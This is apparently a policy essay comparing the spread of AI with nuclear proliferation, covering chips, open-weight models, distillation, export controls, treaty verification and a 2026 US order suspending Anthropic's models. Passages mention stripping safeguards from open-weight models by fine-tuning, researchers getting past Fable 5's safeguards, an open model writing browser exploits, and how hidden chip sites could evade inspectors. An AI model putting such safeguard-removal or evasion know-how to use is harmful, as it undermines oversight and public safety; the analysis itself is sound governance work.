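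Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in the country. Cottier and Bye (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026) estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

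China has enough buildings and electricity for AI but is short of good chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. So China has over two-fifths as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but only about a seventh as much AI compute.

### Chips as the nearest thing to fissile material

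The supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates their production. TSMC in turn depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which few companies can make. Almost all advanced AI chips then go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the chip to its memory, which is why Epoch AI could use customs records to work out where they went.

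No country controls the whole AI supply chain. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby calls complete independence a "crazy objective" because even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 positions that a country could occupy. It distinguishes the positions a country's companies hold from those on its soil. Neither kind by itself gives a government control. Swiss-based companies, for instance, hold nine positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one.

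At the frontier, this bottleneck is in one respect tighter than the nuclear one. Pakistan and North Korea both produced fissile material despite being poor. China is rich, has excellent engineers and badly wants its own chips, yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's whole domestic supply that year.

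This is partly because the goals differ. A government that wants a nuclear deterrent can stop once it has enough plutonium for some weapons, whatever its rivals own, but a company that wants the best AI model has to keep buying compute because its competitors do. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022.

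Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the bottleneck will last. They argue that Chinese companies can eventually copy what the dominant firms do, and have a strong commercial reason to try. The forecasts for Huawei suggest that this won't happen in the next two years, but whether it will happen later is uncertain.

AI chips differ from fissile material most plainly in quantity. Inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium by the kilogram, but factories make millions of AI chips for ordinary commerce. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped around 800,000 of Google's specialised chips in the third quarter of 2026, and Google is one buyer among many. Google and Meta use the same kinds of chips to choose which advertisements people see.

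Chips are hard to track because so many are in circulation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true number could be anywhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggling a third of a nuclear state's plutonium would be among the worst failures in the history of arms control. Unlike plutonium, chips can also be used remotely. A Chinese company can rent them in another country over the internet, which American rules generally permit, subject to some conditions, according to Epoch AI.

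Large data centres are easy to see. Cottier and Bye bought satellite photographs of the Horinger data centre and estimated its power from the type, size and number of cooling units on the roofs. They could tell which buildings were running from water vapour above a tower and coloured smears where fans had moved between exposures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the start of operations to June 2025, so outsiders could have had twenty months' notice.

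A photograph of a data centre reveals much less than one of an enrichment plant. The 90 per cent range for Horinger's computing capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of almost four. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Even an exact count of the chips would not show whether they were being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos.

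### Who can run or use a finished model

Running a copy of a large AI model takes far fewer chips than the vast number needed to train it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, is by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To run the model, a user has to load them into the memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them would just hold the parameters, though in practice the user needs some memory to spare. Compressing the parameters would reduce the number of chips needed. At an assumed $3 an hour per H100, renting 35 costs about $105 an hour.

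A mid-sized company, a university department, a government ministry or a well-funded criminal gang could afford the 35 H100-equivalents needed to run a large model. Perhaps tens of thousands of organisations could do so, but that number is a guess based on the price, because nobody keeps a register of them. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents would make about 570,000 such sets, which roughly limits how many could run at once, and most of those chips are busy with something else. Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, millions of people with a good gaming computer can run a model that matches last year's best, at least on benchmarks.

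The gap between published models and closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, depends on the test. On Epoch AI's general index, the best published models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. On cyber-security tasks, the gap was six to seven months in October. A British government institute that tests AI models found a gap of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

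*How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. The choice of tests also makes Kimi K3 look better than it is. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), notes that on 35 benchmarks published by Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

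The gap also narrows and widens over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares past pairs of models on a scale where 100 is the best result of the era. Meta's open Llama 2 scored about 40 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5. The leaders then pulled ahead again with new kinds of model.

A months-old model can still be dangerous. When developers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix becomes public before most users receive the update, so attackers can study it to work out the flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. It produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Klyman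 and Piliero note that this takes only a little cheap extra training, known as fine-tuning.

The number of people who can obtain a strong model therefore depends heavily on what a few companies choose to publish, and their policies keep changing. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but Meta later moved towards keeping its best models closed, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has been leaning towards closed releases. If all these companies stopped publishing models, new abilities would spread much more slowly, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

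People who use a model through a company's service are the largest group by far. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users. They can do a great deal with a frontier model without possessing it. The company can monitor their use, refuse their requests or close their accounts, so they don't really have AI in the sense that France has nuclear weapons.

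### How the followers keep up

Companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be much further behind if they had to discover everything for themselves. One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a large number of answers from a stronger one. The weaker model gains part of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of the computing that went into the original, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

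Results with newer models are more mixed. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which scored 79.8 per cent on a hard mathematics exam, into several smaller ones. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other tasks. A company that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of task still has to train it by trial and error, which takes more compute. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

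Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, became a political dispute in 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, while about four billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. In April a House of Representatives committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

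This does not mean that Chinese progress is mostly copying. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar who testified at that hearing, described a Chinese effort that runs from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which gives an investor's view, credits Chinese laboratories with world-class researchers and strong models of their own. It argues that distillation helps mainly by shortening the last and most expensive stretch between a good model and a nearly leading one. That seems a fair reading, since Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have no reason to do if copying were enough.

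Stealing the weights would be a more complete shortcut, because the thief gets the finished model with no lag. The victim might not notice, because the original file stays in place, whereas stolen plutonium would be missing from the inventory.

Model weights have leaked before. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. But a stolen model becomes outdated, and a thief who can't train a successor has to steal a newer model to keep up.

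Ideas spread more slowly but are even harder to contain. Researchers change employers, talk to one another and read each other's papers, and knowing that something is possible makes it easier to reproduce. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team with little public information to work from came close to reproducing it within seven months. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had several imitators within months. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess.

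People and ideas also move toward the leading labs, which read DeepSeek's papers and can pay more for talent. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. So the movement of people and ideas spreads ability widely but does little to change who is ahead.

### How quickly the cost falls

Developers also keep improving their training methods and data, so the same ability takes less computing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2023 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as many operations and scores 146 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

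An illustrative sum shows what this could mean for the number of developers. Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to reach today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. The cost after *t* years is $1 billion ÷ *r*^*t*, so it reaches $10 million, a hundredth of the original, when

*t* = ln 100 / ln *r*.

If the cost falls threefold a year, that takes about 4.2 years. Many more organisations can find $10 million than $1 billion.

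Until recently, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress in LLMs was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with rates of about three or four times a year, including Thompson (2025), *The Price of Progress*. Thompson also found that the price of using a model at a given level of performance falls faster, by a factor of five to ten a year.

More recent estimates of how fast training compute requirements fall are higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, examines how fast the compute needed to match an ability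 falls once some model has reached it. It estimates a fall of about twentyfold over the next year, with a range from twofold to two-hundredfold.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Time from $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 years |
| 3× | Earlier estimates | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation for catching up | 1.5 years |
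| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 years |

Tenfold is the best single figure for now because it accounts for the later stages of training, which older estimates mostly missed. It gives an estimate of two years. But Ho calls the evidence "shoddy", and a range from just over one year to almost seven is too wide to plan around.

The calculation also assumes that every developer can get the same efficiency gains, which is doubtful. A tenfold gain each year would add up to a millionfold gain over the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better data, some of it generated by stronger models, and that some methods help only at large scale. In one set of experiments, switching from an older design to the modern one made small training runs 6 times more efficient and runs thirty times larger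 26 times more efficient. A newcomer with a small budget and no access to a stronger model's data would not get the full tenfold gain.

Besides the final training run, a newcomer must pay for failed experiments, staff and the chips needed to use the model afterwards. The price of computing may also change. But a newcomer may not need to train anything. If a company publishes a model of about the same ability within four to ten months, the cost of obtaining it drops to almost nothing long before the two years are up.

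Most importantly, the calculation leaves out growth at the frontier. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year for everyone and the leaders also triple their spending each year, as OpenAI has roughly done with its compute budget. After two years, a follower with $10 million can match today's $1 billion model, but the leaders are spending $9 billion, so the spending gap has grown from a hundredfold to nine-hundredfold. A follower with a fixed budget would fall about four months further behind each year (ln 3 ÷ ln 30 of a year). The open-weight developers have stayed only months behind partly because their budgets have grown too.

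How much it matters that followers lag behind the leaders depends on the danger. A follower who reaches the 2026 frontier in 2028 has gained little if the aim is to have a better model than its rivals. But some dangers depend on a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and a follower whose model can do this poses the danger however far ahead the leaders are. Nuclear weapons are mostly like this, since a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city. Defenders with newer models may be able to counter some older AI abilities, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them, but it is harder to see how they would do so for all of them.

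The comparison with nuclear weapons thus comes out quite differently for training a frontier model and for running a published one.

| | Nuclear weapons | Training a frontier model | Running a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A state programme lasting years; about $60 million for the plants alone in the Livermore estimate of the 1960s | Tens of billions of dollars a year in compute for the leaders | Free to download; perhaps $100 an hour for the largest |
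| Bottleneck | Fissile material | Advanced chips in very large numbers | A few dozen chips, which anyone may be able to rent |
| Visibility | Plants are conspicuous and the material leaves traces | Data centres are conspicuous, but their purpose is not | Close to none |
| Copying | Every weapon needs its own material | Rivals can copy methods and distil outputs, but still need compute | Anyone can duplicate the file at almost no cost |
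| Type of holder | Nine states | About five American companies, with roughly ten mostly Chinese ones some months behind | Companies, universities, governments, criminals and private individuals |

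## Can the spread of AI be limited as the spread of nuclear weapons was?

Governments could probably slow the spread of new frontier models for some years, because training one takes many scarce chips. They cannot recall a model that a company has already published. How much that matters depends on what a government is trying to prevent, and people who argue about AI non-proliferation often have different aims.

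Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model altogether. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, whose members sell nuclear materials to countries that want power stations and refuse countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think nothing in AI does, because people smuggle chips, rivals may eventually learn to make them, and anyone can copy technical knowledge indefinitely.

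They also think a cartel would achieve less with AI, because AI's value grows gradually. A nuclear cartel gets nearly everything it wants by keeping a country from its first bomb, but an AI cartel would gain much less by keeping a country a year behind, especially if last year's models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. Horowitz and Kahn point out that states would then have far less reason to stockpile the controlled chips, and that controls on the most advanced hardware would miss most of the uses that matter.

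The NPT also relies on a distinction between civil and military use, which AI lacks. A treaty that permitted civil AI and banned military AI would give inspectors almost nothing to look for, because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket and supplies for an army.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could confine AI in general to a handful of countries, but they are weaker arguments against controlling particular abilities. Horowitz and Kahn say it is still unclear whether AI helps unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They add that a larger supply of physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier to get, and that nobody regulates degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, while a thousand people can download the same model in an afternoon. This danger also depends on whether a model reaches a fixed level of ability,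 so its value to someone seeking such a weapon is closer to all-or-nothing.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for things many people already have, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. That approach should suit companies that need their customers' trust. Airlines, for example, follow aviation rules partly because they want to land in other countries. But a terrorist who has downloaded a model can use it without any certification.

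### Controls with a narrower aim

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that several states will have advanced AI, and concentrate on keeping its most dangerous abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for high-end chips, and officials would check in person that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip can also estimate its own location from how long signals take to travel between it and known landmarks, and its built-in software could disable it in a country where it isn't allowed.

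Hendrycks and colleagues don't think an AI company can keep its model weights from a determined superpower. They say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers in most American AI companies, and that removing them would drive away talent the companies need. They therefore aim for security that would stop a well-funded terrorist group. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

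Sebastian Mallaby proposed an AI version of the NPT bargain on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026). The United States and China would agree that powerful open-weight models are too dangerous to publish. They would then help supply AI to any country that wanted it and agreed not to publish such models. Mallaby thinks the two could impose this on other countries, because most depend on American chips and data centres and only China has any hope of building an alternative.

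Under this bargain, governments would have to distinguish models that stay on a company's servers from models that anyone can download, instead of civil AI from military AI. That is much easier because nobody can publish a model in secret. Companies would also keep the power to cut off abusers, as Mallaby says Anthropic and OpenAI both did during a cyberattack in Mexico.

Someone would still have to judge which models are too dangerous to publish. The ban would also not affect models already in circulation. One of these is GLM-5.3, the open-weight Chinese model that wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser, so the agreement may already be too late for hacking, though there may still be time for biological weapons.

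Chris McGuire, who worked on the American chip controls in President Biden's White House, raised other objections on the same podcast. Constitutional protection of free speech may limit what Congress can do about published models. McGuire also said that Chinese officials see arms control as something the United States used to weaken the Soviet Union, and that China joined the NPT only in 1992. But McGuire agreed that no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to produce. The two mainly disagreed about whether Washington can deny China chips and still expect its help.

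### How inspectors would check a limit on training

Stricter proposals would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model. One of the most detailed is MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could go on using existing models, but the limit on new ones would be low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, which took about four times the permitted amount of computing.

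To check such a limit, each government would first declare its AI chips and their locations, and the operators would report what they were running. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start this work immediately if governments let them in. These first steps resemble what the IAEA does with declared uranium.

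The inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, and here the resemblance to nuclear inspections weakens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. Security features inside the chips could record their activity, and devices on the cables could intercept the data passing between them. Power meters could show how hard the chips had worked. Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared training run on a separate, trusted computer and compare the results.

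The inspectors would then check whether the declared work matched what the chips could have done. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40 per cent of its rated speed), can perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the meters show that the chips were heavily used all month but the operator has declared only 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 6 × 10²⁴ are unaccounted for, which is enough to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

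Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get around the chip features and attached devices until engineers make substantial progress on them. Governments already have spies and could set up whistleblower schemes and staff interviews much sooner. It is unclear how well any of these methods would work against a state that chose its people carefully.

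New chips should be easier to control than new uranium, because they come from so few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, suggest tracking each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and stopping production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. If that worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

That search is the weakest part of the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs industrial cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on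 a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which seems right only for large ones. Even those may go undetected if their owners try hard to conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although they rely on public research and intelligence agencies may do better.

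Whether a hidden site of a given size matters depends on where the treaty sets the limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, but other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. With *n* hidden chips working at the speed assumed above, a training run of *C* operations takes

*t* = *C* ÷ (*n* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Hidden H100s | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
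|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Hardly at all | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless concealed | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A secret project would also need chips for experiments, so the real times would be longer. But the table shows why Scher and colleagues would allow only 16 chips outside monitored sites. It also shows that a higher limit is easier to enforce but allows more powerful models. Inspectors could enforce a limit of 10²⁷ with some confidence, since a cheat would need around 100,000 hidden chips to break it within a year. But that limit is about fifteen times the estimated training compute of GPT-5, so it would allow models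 well beyond those of 2025. A limit of 10²⁴ would rule out many more models, but a cheat could break it within a month in an inconspicuous building.

The limit would also have to fall over time. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability drops tenfold a year. At that rate, a secret project that needs 10,000 chips this year would need 1,000 next year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Such research may be harder to police than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI research needs relatively few chips, and that chips and data centres are its only bulky physical parts. Inspectors would have to rely on informers, interviews and sting operations.

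Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI chip inspectors would, for two reasons. A state that has undeclared enriched uranium has broken its agreement, but inspectors who found undeclared chips would need to know what the chips had been used for to judge how serious the violation was. Uranium also leaves traces, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip.

The reward for cheating could also be larger with AI. A secret training run could matter a great deal if every other developer had stopped, whereas a few extra warheads would change little between Russia and the United States, which have thousands each. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty they propose, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They want a text ready in case a crisis changes people's minds.

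### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried a much quicker approach, restricting who could use a model. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to protect software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

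At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department in the form of an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China. This one required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

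The law firm Mayer Brown examined the legal basis for the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

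The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic could comply only by turning both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An internet company can usually tell which country a customer is in, but it can't distinguish a French citizen in Chicago from any other user there.

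Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. As far as the company could tell, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on eight other models. All of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the one working demonstration of an attack that Fable had produced.

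The company also argued that nobody can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so a government that withdrew models over such narrow failures would halt almost all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a clear and fair process for doing so. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the results of its own tests, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had little else to judge by.

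The department began to ease its controls on 26 June, when a second letter let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos again. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. On the same day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The department withdrew its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable was available to the public again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company had also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable future models.

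The order was extremely effective at stopping people from using the model. Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and it could cut them all off because every request went through servers it controlled. No supplier of nuclear technology has ever had such control over technology it had already delivered. But this control depended entirely on Anthropic having kept the weights private. If the company had published them on 9 June, the order three days later would have come too late to stop people from running their own copies.

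Governments therefore have more control over companies that already restrict their models than over companies that give them away. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order looks even weaker, because a foreigner who lost access to Fable could have done the same work with Kimi. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

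### Chip export controls

Chips are physical goods, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. The rules cover any such chip made with American technology, wherever the factory is. McGuire said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that nobody can currently make advanced chips without American technology, since five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan produce most of the chipmaking equipment.

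American policy on which AI chips can be sold to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. McGuire, who called the policy "incoherent", said in early 2026 that the government had approved some H200 sales but that probably none of the chips had arrived yet. The administration had also stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on AI data centres around the world without replacing it.

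Chinese companies can also rent chips legally, even from American cloud companies, and Mallaby thought this loophole might be bigger than the part of the policy that works. Renting from an American company does have one advantage for Washington, because the company could cut off a Chinese customer if it knew who the customer was.

Smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Smuggling does less damage to chip controls than to nuclear controls, because AI developers need chips in such large numbers. Without the smuggled chips, China would have had about two-thirds as much compute. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, that difference equals roughly two months of progress (log₁₀ 1.5 of a year).

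The same calculation suggests that export controls delay Chinese developers by months rather than years. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which would put it about ten months ahead. Chinese models have in fact trailed by seven months on average. The estimate is rough because it treats efficiency and chips as interchangeable, which they are only up to a point. It also attributes the whole compute gap to the controls, though the United States would probably have more compute even without them.

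McGuire and Mallaby disagree about whether such a delay is worth having. McGuire thinks the delay will grow as frontier models need more and more chips, and notes that Chinese developers complain of a shortage. Mallaby replies that a country three to six months behind can make up the difference by putting AI to use faster. In a New York Times op-ed, which The Wire China describes, Mallaby went further and wrote that the controls had failed. On the podcast he also argued that the controls had hurt diplomacy, because a country that the United States treats as the enemy will not help it keep AI from terrorists. McGuire answered that the Biden administration had considered working with China and decided that a large American lead was safer.

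The policy has probably had some success in delaying the spread of AI, but it has done much less to prevent it, since Chinese companies have published many of the best open-weight models in the world while the controls were in force.

### Where international agreement stands

Governments have agreed on very little so far. On 9 November 2026 France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

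Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). By comparison, governments took 23 years after Hiroshima to produce the NPT, and they managed it only because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it. The United States and China together have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, so an agreement without them would not cover most frontier training. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks, according to The Wire China.

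## Does the danger rise with the number of holders?

Each new holder of a dangerous technology might misuse it, but may also make the other holders more careful by giving them someone to fear. Political scientists have argued since the early 1980s about which effect is stronger for nuclear weapons. If the added caution outweighed the added risk of misuse, for AI as well as for nuclear weapons, the large number of AI holders would be much less alarming.

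### Waltz and Sagan

The best-known optimist, the American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that leaders go to war when they expect to win, or expect to lose little if defeated. Germany and France both hoped for victory in 1914, although each thought the two sides were about equally strong. An attacker can't reason this way about a nuclear-armed enemy, because it may lose several cities even if its army wins every battle. The enemy needs only a few warheads that might survive a first strike, and no general can promise to destroy them all. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command said it could certainly destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee destroying the rest.

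Waltz expected new nuclear states to be at least as careful as the old ones, since weak countries have more to fear. Even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom many Westerners thought irrational, became cautious when foreign retaliation might have cost them power. Waltz also pointed out that nobody had used nuclear weapons when two or more states had them. The United States was the only holder when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

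Two conditions in this argument make it hard to apply to AI. First, Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, so that states would have time to learn to live with them, and thought rapid spread might be destabilising. Open-weight AI developers are months behind the leaders. Second, he was defending the spread of nuclear weapons in a world dominated by two great powers, not several. He believed two were safer because each knows exactly whom to watch, and he was relaxed about new nuclear states partly because he expected the superpowers to stay far ahead of them.

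The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote the standard reply, *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of an article from 1994. His objection, which does not depend on mad dictators, is that governments entrust their nuclear weapons to large organisations, usually military ones, that follow fixed routines, pursue their own interests and sometimes cover up mistakes. Deterrence is stable only if nuclear states do not attack rivals that are about to get the bomb, their own weapons can survive a surprise attack, and no weapon goes off by accident or without authority. Sagan examined how well states had met these requirements, which Waltz assumed they would meet because it was so obviously in their interest.

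China tested its first bomb in 1964 but took until the early 1980s to build missiles that could reliably survive a Soviet attack. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages to a missile-submarine base through an undersea cable, and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. An American submarine crew found and tapped it.

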